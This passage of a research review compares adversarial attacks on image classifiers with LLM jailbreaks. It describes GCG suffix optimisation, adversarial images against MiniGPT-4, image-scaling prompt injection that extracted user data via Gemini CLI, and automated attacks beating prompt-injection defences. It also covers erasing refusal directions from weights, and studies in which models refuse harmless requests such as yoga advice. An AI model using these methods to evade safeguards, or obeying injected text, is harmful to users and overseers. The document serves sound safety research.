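1. At each of the 20 positions in the suffix, the algorithm uses the gradient to shortlist the 256 replacement tokens that should reduce the loss most. This gives 5,120 candidates out of 640,000.
2. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each one to measure the actual loss.
3. It keeps the best and starts again, for 500 steps.

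The whole attack therefore tests 500 × 512 = 256,000 suffixes. The strongest version of projected gradient descent in Mądry and colleagues' comparison took only twenty steps per image and did not need to test alternatives at each step. GCG uses the gradient only to narrow down the candidates, because the gradient's estimates aren't accurate enough to rely on without checking.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older optimisers on two open models. The table shows how often each method made the model output an exact harmful string, and how often a single suffix, optimised on 25 requests, worked on 100 new ones.

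| Method | Exact string, Vicuna-7B | Exact string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | New requests, Vicuna-7B | New requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

GBDA and PEZ are the closest to the image methods because they treat tokens as continuous quantities during the search. Both failed almost completely. AutoPrompt is nearly the same algorithm as GCG, except that it chooses one position in advance and considers replacements only there. This difference accounts for AutoPrompt's lower success rate on Llama-2, 35% compared with 84% for GCG.

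These 2023 results are from small models and may be somewhat too high. Rando and colleagues note that early jailbreak research, including the GCG paper, judged success with crude proxies such as searching the reply for particular phrases. The suffixes also worked on several commercial models, which is relevant to whether the two kinds of model share features, as discussed later.

### GCG-style attacks in 2025 and 2026

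GCG has had mixed results on more recent models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of one suffix, optimised on 25 harmful requests, against three open models from 2024. The suffix made Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B give agreeing answers, but these were about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips. Their average harmfulness scores on the 25 requests were 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.286, and almost as high on new requests. The Qwen results show the weakness of optimising for agreement, as GCG does, because a suffix can make a model agree without making it give any harmful information.

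Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other methods. But when they attacked a model protected by RPO, a defence that adds an optimised block of text to the prompt, their gradient attack succeeded almost as often as their reinforcement-learning attack (96% versus 98%).

Researchers may also have been using poor optimisers. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code more than 30 existing attack algorithms and had them repeatedly try to write a better one. The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Because this model does a classifier's job, the attacker again has a clear output to aim for, the label "safe". On 40 queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics that the agents had not used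 in development, the best existing algorithm succeeded 48% of the time and the best new one 80%, with the same amount of computation.

The second experiment is more informative about why text attacks fail. The agents developed algorithms to make three older models output random sequences of ten tokens. The researchers then used the best algorithm for prompt injection, trying to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, output one fixed word. It succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The algorithm's advantage in searching therefore carried over to a model and a kind of attack it was not designed for. This supports Carlini and colleagues' view that earlier attacks missed real vulnerabilities because their optimisers were weak.

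Most of the improvement in *Claudini* came from combining and tuning published ideas. When the researchers gave the agent running Claude Opus 4.6 only GCG instead of the full collection, its best loss on one of the random-output tasks was 2.12 rather than 0.12. Existing methods seem to have had a lot of room for improvement.

All of these attacks need the model's weights. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) calls white-box optimisation infeasible against proprietary models, since companies that sell access to a model do not give customers its gradients. The attacker then has to develop the attack on an open model and rely on it transferring to the proprietary one.

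### Images as a way into a language model

Many language models now accept images, which gives the attacker a continuous input again. In the open models that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2023, a vision network converts the image into vectors, and the language model processes them alongside the text embeddings. The attacker can compute gradients from the language model's output back through the vision network to every pixel. The attacker can then use projected gradient descent, replacing the classifier's loss with one based on the probability that the model begins a harmful response.

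Carlini and colleagues optimised images to attack four versions of three models, starting from random noise and running at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on all four, including a version of MiniGPT-4 whose developers had trained it with human feedback. The best text optimiser had succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, one of the language models behind these systems. The tests differed, though, because the image attacker could change the entire picture with no meaningful limit, while the text attacker had 30 tokens.

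Qi and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need a new image for each request. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and ran 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent to find one image that made all of them more likely. They then gave MiniGPT-4 this image with 40 harmful instructions, most of which had little to do with the sentences. In one version, they started from a photograph of a panda and used a perturbation budget of 16/255. The share of harmful replies to requests about violence and crime rose from 50.1% with the ordinary panda to 80.0% with the altered one. For requests that expressed hostility towards humanity, it rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

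This attack carries over most clearly from image classifiers, since it uses the same algorithm and the same kind of limit on how much the image can change. But the well-known adversarial panda causes a classifier to give one wrong label, while this panda image made the model more likely to comply with many requests that the attacker had not optimised for. Qi and colleagues compare the process to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising its input and leaving its weights unchanged.

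Qi and colleagues also ran a text attack with the same loss and the same 66 sentences, using 32 tokens, the number that the image takes up in MiniGPT-4. They report that the text attack needed about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and reached a higher loss, even though only the panda had a limit on how much it could be changed. The text attack was more effective than the panda on requests to write disinformation, producing harmful replies 68.9% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the panda and 48.9% for the ordinary image. On violence and crime, the text attack reduced harmful replies to 24.0%.

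The text optimiser in this comparison was AutoPrompt, which GCG clearly beat on Llama-2 a few weeks later. Qi and colleagues noted that better optimisers might narrow the gap, and it has probably narrowed somewhat since. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of continuous inputs, because the attack could adjust about 150,000 values in the image but only 32 tokens in the text.

The threat extended beyond small open models. Qi and colleagues say OpenAI found similar problems in private tests of GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model with image input, and added protections before release.

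### Hiding text in an image that the software will shrink

Another attack on image classifiers also works on language models, and it doesn't use the model's gradients. Many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model. In 2019 and 2020, researchers working on classifiers designed images that look like one thing at full size and another after shrinking. Trail of Bits used the same idea against language models in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The Open Source For You article *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts* traces the attack to a 2020 paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig.

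The simplest shrinking method shows why this is possible. To reduce an image to a quarter of its width and height, software can keep one pixel from each block of 16 and discard the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can control the whole small image by changing about 6% of the large one. Other methods blend several neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to solve for the changes. If $S$ is the shrinking operation and $t$ is the small image the attacker wants, the problem is roughly:

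$$\min_{d}\; \|d\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x + d) \approx t$$

Common shrinking methods multiply pixel values by fixed weights and add them up, so finding an image that shrinks to a chosen result is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly. Anamorpher, the Trail of Bits tool for making these images, uses least-squares optimisation, according to a talk summary by one of its developers published by AI Tinkerers.

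An attack on a classifier would hide an image of a different object, but Trail of Bits hid written instructions, and the language model followed them. The attack extracted a user's data in Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. Trail of Bits says it also worked on Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, and the Genspark assistant. SecurityWeek explains that users of a command-line tool may never see the shrunken image, so they have little chance of noticing the instructions.

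This attack works on both kinds of system because the image-processing software gives the model a different picture from the one the user saw. The cause isn't a statistical weakness in the model, which may read that picture correctly. A person who looked at the small image would see the same words. The consequences are worse for a language model because it can treat those words as an instruction and act on them, a problem known as prompt injection.

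### People against algorithms

Nasr and colleagues write that simple programs such as projected gradient descent broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could by hand. Researchers then built similar programs for language models, but skilled people trying things out routinely did better. Image classifiers were unusual in this respect. In ordinary computer security, most new attacks come from human ingenuity with some help from tools.

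In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the optimised suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5. One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of these requests, and nearly all of them worked. The suffix was still attached, so the rewording didn't succeed alone, but changing a few ordinary words was enough to make the attack work when 500 steps of optimisation had not been.

Rando and colleagues attribute the human advantage partly to what the algorithms search for. People use role-play, long conversations and methods of persuasion borrowed from social engineering, all of which are hard to express as a loss function. GCG changes one token at a time and usually produces gibberish. To get from one persuasive paragraph to another, it would have to pass through many versions that make no sense, most of which would probably have a higher loss.

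Sources disagree about whether optimisation algorithms or people are better at attacking language models. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that optimisation-based attacks often succeed more than manually designed ones. Both views could be correct, because an algorithm with access to the weights may well beat a fixed list of prompts that people wrote for other models, and still lose to an expert who can study the target model and adapt.

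By 2025, researchers had also built automated attackers that work with the meaning of text. Nasr and colleagues used two, neither of which needs gradients from the target model. In the first, a language model suggests attacks, and reinforcement learning uses the score of each attack to train it to suggest better ones. The second is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of attacks and uses a language model to rewrite the most promising ones.

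"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 recent defences, using the attack judged most likely to work against each, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, were meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but a genetic algorithm succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

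Automated attackers have become much stronger, but people were still ahead as of October 2025. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario of the competition, and Nasr and colleagues still describe them as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence. The researchers want better automated attackers because human ones are expensive and vary in skill. The two can't be ranked precisely, because a count of successful human attacks isn't directly comparable to an algorithm's success rate.

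Like projected gradient descent, the successful algorithms propose a change, measure its effect, keep what works and repeat. For text, however, the best proposals seem to come from another language model rather than a gradient. Attack by optimisation has therefore carried over to language models better than the specific gradient-based method that made it so effective on images.

### One attack on both kinds of model

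Few studies try the same attack on classifiers and language models. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, using a method that makes small changes to a text and needs no gradients from the target. The attack first deletes each token in turn to find which ones affect the result most. A small network then generates up to 40 replacements for each important token, and the attack tries them until one works or it runs out of queries. Chen and colleagues train this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the target's confidence in the correct label falls.

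The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language-processing network from 2018, trained to classify how two sentences are related. For the language models, Chen and colleagues used harmful requests and counted a reply as correct if a separate safety model judged it safe. They ran the attacks with two judges, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's Moderation API. They compared their method with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the whole request. Lower numbers in the table mean a more successful attack.

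| Target | What counts as correct | RL-ATTACK | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, three test sets | Right label | 0.8% to 2.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Safe reply (Llama Guard / OpenAI) | 11.5% / 42.0% | 28.0% / 40.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Safe reply (Llama Guard / OpenAI) | 82.0% / 81.0% | 98.0% / 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Safe reply (Llama Guard / OpenAI) | 92.6% / 84.0% | 77.6% / 97.0% |

The classifiers failed almost completely after an average of 13 to 16 queries, with 3% to 5% of the tokens changed. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest language model in the study, stayed safe in most cases. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also did badly, at least according to Llama Guard, so the results don't show that language models in general are more robust to small changes than classifiers. Llama 2 dates from the same year as the GPT-3.5 models that Zou and colleagues attacked, and it resisted much better, so neither the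 type of model nor its age alone explains the results.

The attack was also easier on the classifiers because Chen and colleagues trained the attacking network against the same BERT classifiers that it later attacked. For the language models, they saved money by training it against Llama Guard instead. The network learned to alter harmful requests so that Llama Guard would classify them as safe, and they hoped the same changes would work on the language models. A network trained directly on GPT-5.4-mini might have done better. However, the results may also overstate the attack's success on language models, because the table has no row for unaltered requests to them and some of the unsafe replies might have occurred without any attack.

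The choice of judge mattered almost as much as the choice of attack. With Llama Guard as the judge, PAIR got unsafe replies from GPT-5.4-mini in 22.4% of cases and RL-ATTACK in 7.4%. With OpenAI's judge, the rates were 3.0% for PAIR and 16.0% for RL-ATTACK. It is therefore unclear whether small changes or complete rewriting works better on this model. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because their answers can be checked against the correct labels in the test set.

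Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-5, Claude or Gemini Pro, because the companies that run them automatically ban accounts that send harmful prompts, sometimes after only a few. Researchers can usually download an image classifier and attack it as many times as they like.

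## Is a refusal a hidden classifier's decision?

Safety training may give a language model an internal classifier that sorts requests into those to refuse and those to answer, even though the model has no "refuse" label among its outputs. If so, a jailbreak is an evasion attack on that classifier, much like adding "non-spam" words to an email to get it past a filter. This hypothesis is the strongest mechanistic form of the claim that classifiers and language models share a weakness.

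In one sense, a refusal is a classifier's decision by definition, because a model that refuses some requests and answers others is sorting requests into two groups. The more interesting claim is about how the model works: that an identifiable part of it makes the decision, that changing this part changes whether the model refuses and little else, and that jailbreaks succeed by acting on this part. Researchers can test all of this on models with public weights.

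### One direction that controls refusal

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers that represents what the model has computed about it so far. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. If $\mu$ is the average activation for the harmful requests and $\nu$ the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is their difference:

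$$r = \mu - \nu$$

They computed this difference at every layer and at several tokens just before the reply, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. To erase the direction from an activation $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, suppose $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 5)$. Then $\hat{r}\cdot x = 7$, and subtracting $7\hat{r} = (4.2, 5.6)$ from $x$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. This new activation has no component along $\hat{r}$, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and its component at right angles to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged.

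Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Erasing the direction at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, while adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They also made the erasure permanent by editing the weights, and compared the result with other jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 7.0% of requests before the edit and 79.2% after. GCG, which used a separate suffix for each request, got harmful answers to 79.5%. For the largest model in each family, the edit changed scores on three tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories,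 fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

The quantity $\hat{r}\cdot x$ is a weighted sum, like the score in the linear classifier described earlier. If a model refuses whenever this score is above some threshold, its refusals come from a simple classifier.

But the results on Llama-2 suggest that something besides the score also prevents harmful answers. The edited 70-billion-weight model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without its default system prompt, but only 4.4% with it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than a decision to refuse.

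### Extracting the classifier

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) claim that a hidden classifier decides whether a language model refuses a request, and they try to extract it. They attach a small classification layer to part of the model's network and train this layer to predict whether the full model will refuse. The best extracted classifiers used only 20% of the network and agreed well with the full model, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) above 80%.

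Agreement on ordinary requests is fairly weak evidence, because a separate program could learn to predict refusals from the wording of the requests without having anything in common with the model's own mechanism. The attack results are more convincing. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built attacks against a classifier extracted from half of Llama 2. These attacks succeeded 70% of the time on the whole model, compared with 22% when the whole model was attacked directly. If the extracted classifier had nothing to do with the model's decision, inputs that fooled it should not have worked so well on the whole model.

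The attack probably became easier because changing the extracted classifier's choice between two labels is simpler than making the full model more likely to begin its response in a particular way. It is also much more like evading a spam filter. However, classifiers extracted from less than half of the network agreed less well with the full model on adversarial inputs. A small part of the network may be enough to predict how a model handles ordinary requests, but not to capture what attackers exploit.

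### How a suffix changes the decision

If refusal depends on a threshold, a suffix should work when it pushes the score below that threshold. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured this push on four small models. They used GCG to create 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. If $a_i$ is the activation for request $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the activation after adding suffix $j$, the push is:

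$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i\cdot r - a_{ij}\cdot r$$

With a threshold $\tau$, the suffix would succeed if $\Delta_{ij} > a_i\cdot r - \tau$. Suffixes with a larger push should then work on more requests, and requests that start with a lower score should be easier to jailbreak. Ball and colleagues found both patterns. They also found that a suffix made for one request works slightly better on others with a similar meaning, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success.

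We would expect these results if suffixes were evading a roughly linear classifier. The fit isn't perfect, because changes at right angles to the refusal direction also helped predict success, though their effect was smaller and varied from model to model.

Arditi and colleagues also examined how an adversarial suffix produces this effect in a small Qwen model. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew mainly on the harmful request, but they drew on the suffix instead when it was present. This was a preliminary test with one suffix and one model.

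Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the effect on a much larger scale, with 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful requests. Most of their experiments used Gemma2-2B. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different parts of the later text. Nearly all of the jailbreaks failed when they blocked the flow to the few formatting tokens that chat software places between the user's message and the model's reply. Blocking other routes only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

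They then tried the reverse, replacing the attention outputs at the formatting tokens in failed attacks with those from successful attacks on the same requests. Most of the failed attacks now succeeded, although the prompt text was unchanged. The suffix therefore has most of its effect before the model writes its first token, as the hidden-classifier account predicts.

Ben-Tov and colleagues call this process "hijacking". In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last formatting token as other kinds of suffix did, and the harmful request contributed very little. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also hijacked most strongly. Suppressing hijacking cut the attack's success rate by at least half and had little effect on the model's usefulness.

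A hijacking suffix prevents information about the request from reaching the place where the model forms its response, and does not seem to disguise the request itself. This is still evasion, but it depends on how attention works, so it may have no counterpart in a classifier without attention. Handwritten jailbreaks did not produce the same unusually strong effect, so hijacking probably explains optimised suffixes better than it explains jailbreaks in general.

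### A decision made in the first few tokens

Safety training also seems to concentrate the decision whether to refuse at the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with versions that had only been pre-trained. Within harmful answers, each pair's next-token predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

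A short calculation shows why this is a problem. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training reduces the first factor to one in a million but leaves the second at 0.5. The model will almost never give this answer by itself. But if an attacker gets the model past the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.5.

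Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the opening of a harmful answer. The model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when they supplied five tokens, and 57.0% when they supplied 40. A version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when they started its replies with an apology and a refusal. Pre-training had already taught the model how refusals usually continue, so safety training only needed to teach it to start one.

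They suggest that ordinary training does little to teach the model more than this. People who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

Unlike an image classifier, a language model could still change course after its first output. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to do this with 256 examples of replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After this training, the five-token attack succeeded only 2.8% of the time. GCG's success rate on one set of requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, even though the training examples contained no adversarial suffixes.

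More recent work suggests that shallow safety training is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, this lowered the probability of unsafe tokens 2.7 times as much as a standard method did. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques, and the three safest were all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Most of the experiments on refusal directions and suffixes used smaller or older models that answer immediately, so it is unclear whether a reasoning model's refusal also depends on a single early decision.

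### One direction or several?

Later studies have found that a model can have more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with gradients instead of averaging activations. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions. Any mixture of these directions with non-negative weights also controlled refusal, at least to some extent, so each set defines a cone containing infinitely many refusal directions.

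Two refusal directions can be at right angles without being independent mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one direction weakened another, at right angles to it, in later layers. The erasure doesn't affect the second direction immediately, but later layers transform the activation non-linearly, which can mix the two. They therefore looked for directions that could each be erased without changing the strength of the others at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together produced more harmful answers than erasing the direction computed from averages.

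An attacker can also suppress one of these independent directions through the prompt. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to do this, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Some kinds involved crime or hate speech, while others had nothing to do with safety, such as refusals of incomplete questions or of tasks the model could not do. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

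Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on requests the model should refuse and at least 93% on harmless ones. The kind of refusal varied, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing short expressions of confusion.

Erasing directions gave different results. A direction computed from a single category removed at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, but one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. These results may also help explain why a single direction worked so well for Arditi and colleagues, who drew their harmful requests from four datasets.

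These findings count against the simplest version of the hidden-classifier account, in which refusal depends on one linear score. A low score along one direction is therefore not enough to predict that a model will comply. Refusal could still come from a hidden classifier that combines many features, as image classifiers do.

### Different jailbreaks leave different traces

Jailbreaks don't all affect the refusal direction in the same way, which is a harder problem for the account. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts make a model's activations match the refusal direction much less closely. *HARC* (2026) measured refusal and harmfulness separately and found three patterns. It tested PAIR, the rewriting attack mentioned earlier; DAN, a handwritten prompt that asks the model to play an unrestricted character; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming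 task.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Intact | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Reversed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN is consistent with evading a refusal decision, and CodeAttack with making a harmful request look harmless. A single refusal score doesn't explain PAIR, because the refusal signal was active and the model still complied. *HARC* argues that by the time the refusal signal becomes strong in the reply, the model is already committed to answering. Alternatively, the direction *HARC* measured may not be the one that determines whether the model refuses these prompts.

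An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), also found a mismatch. Successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models tested. But the jailbreaks that reduced it most, which used distracting tasks or poems, were not the ones that succeeded most often. This suggests that a jailbreak's success depends on more than how much it lowers the signal.

Jailbreaks leave traces in a model's activations that a detector can use. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) collected activations from several models as the models processed jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. They reduced the activations to a small number of recurring patterns and trained a simple classifier on those patterns. The two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate groups, with similar results across models.

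However, a signal that reveals a jailbreak need not be part of the refusal mechanism. Kadali and Papalexakis included models with no safety training, which have no trained refusal decision for a jailbreak to evade. The detector may have detected only the unusual style of jailbreak prompts. The researchers warn that a layer can separate the two kinds of prompt without causing the jailbreak.

They also skipped the layers where the jailbreak signal was strongest, which blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left the model's behaviour unchanged on 94% of ordinary prompts. But the model was a version of Llama 3.1 whose refusal behaviour had already been removed, so the result is weak evidence about how a normal model decides to refuse. Detectors of this kind may still be useful. Anthropic reported in 2025 that detectors that read a model's activations could reduce the cost of a monitoring system more than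 tenfold, although it had not tested them against attackers who target the detectors.

### Complying without misreading the request

An attack that fools an image classifier makes it misclassify the image, because the classification is its final output. A language model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction appeared at the end of the user's request, and the refusal direction in the formatting tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal without removing the model's internal assessment of harm.

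*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that gets Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to comply with harmful requests. During the attack, a monitor reading the model's activations still identified 100% of the harmful requests, with no false alarms. The activations contained the information the model needed to refuse, but it did not lead to a refusal.

Strengthening the harm signal by adding the harm direction to the activations restored refusal on 71% to 83% of the harmful requests at the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. The signal is therefore much better for detecting harm than for controlling the model.

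The model's assessment of harm can become clearer as it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally introduce a reply into the middle of harmful replies. A linear classifier reading the model's internal state at those tokens could tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and the signal grew stronger as the reply went on. This held across several model families, including Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Safety training may look shallow in a model's output even when the model still represents the harm internally.

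Changing the required answer format may also be enough to affect refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they have to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. It uses questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the same kind of refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues. A model could understand such a question and still not refuse, since a single letter cannot contain an apology or an explanation.

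Refusal may involve at least two steps: recognising that a request is harmful and acting on that recognition. An attack on the first step closely resembles an adversarial example, because it causes the model to misclassify its input. An attack on the second step is harder to match with anything in an ordinary classifier.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

The two-way account also omits partial compliance. A model can answer the harmless part of a request, leave out the dangerous details, or give a reply too vague to help the attacker. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) counts softening or sanitising content for safety reasons as safety behaviour, even when the model does not openly refuse. Searching only for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss these cases, so Arditi and colleagues used one score for refusal phrases and another for whether the reply was unsafe.

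Ben-Tov and colleagues graded replies from 0 to 1, counting those above 0.65 as successful jailbreaks, those below 0.35 as failures, and the rest as borderline. In some of the failures, the model began by agreeing to help and then refused. A single decision made before the reply could not easily explain that change.

A classifier could have extra labels for partial answers, or give a score instead of a label. But a score computed before the reply starts would not show which details the model will leave out several paragraphs later. Those omissions also depend on what the model has written so far and the information it has about the subject.

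Getting past the refusal is therefore only part of a jailbreak. An attacker who gets an advertisement past a spam filter has succeeded, because the message is already written. But a language model that doesn't refuse a harmful request still has to write the answer, which may be useless to the attacker, as it was when the Qwen models gave fitness tips.

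## Do attacks on both exploit the same kind of features, and do they transfer for the same reason?

An adversarial suffix can push a language model's activations away from refusal, but this doesn't explain why a string of gibberish has that effect, or why it can also work on a model the attacker never had access to. Researchers faced the same two puzzles with images several years earlier, and their most influential answer was that classifiers learn real patterns in the data that people cannot see. If language models do the same with text, both kinds of model may be vulnerable to these attacks for the same reason.

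### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to flip

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data. A classifier trained only to be accurate will use any pattern that predicts the label. A cat's ears predict "cat", but so might a faint texture that no person would notice, and training only for accuracy does not favor the ears over the texture.

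They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two possible labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after the attacker makes the worst change $d$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{d}\; y\, f(x+d)\Big] > 0$$

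Suppose the ears have an average agreement of 0.8, and the attacker can lower this by only 0.1. The ears are a robust feature because their agreement is still 0.7 after the attack. If the texture's agreement starts at 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2, and the texture then points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

To test whether attacks exploit such features, they built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

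1. They took an image, such as a dog, and chose a new label, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled the image "cat". To a person, it still looked like a dog.
3. They stored the altered image with the label "cat" and repeated this for the whole training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

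The new classifier did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% that guessing would achieve. This suggests that the pixel changes exploited more than accidental quirks of the original classifier, because otherwise the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats. The table also includes Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
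|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each old label always replaced by the same new one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the hardest test because every dog is labeled "cat", so a classifier that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats. A classifier trained on these images can do well on ordinary photographs only by using the invisible patterns. The researcher Gabriel Goh found that, with random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the pixel changes happen to add. That explanation is less plausible in the last row, where learning from visible features leads to wrong answers.

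Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the suspected cause. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used an ordinary classifier to choose the features instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" does not claim that non-robust features are the only cause of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that don't exploit these features. His images did not transfer to other models, and a classifier trained on them did not learn to recognise ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples seem to be specific to one network.

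### Useful for what kind of training?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a pattern can predict labels without containing much information about the image. They trained models in four ways on images that contained only non-robust features. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a model to match altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on what each model had learned.

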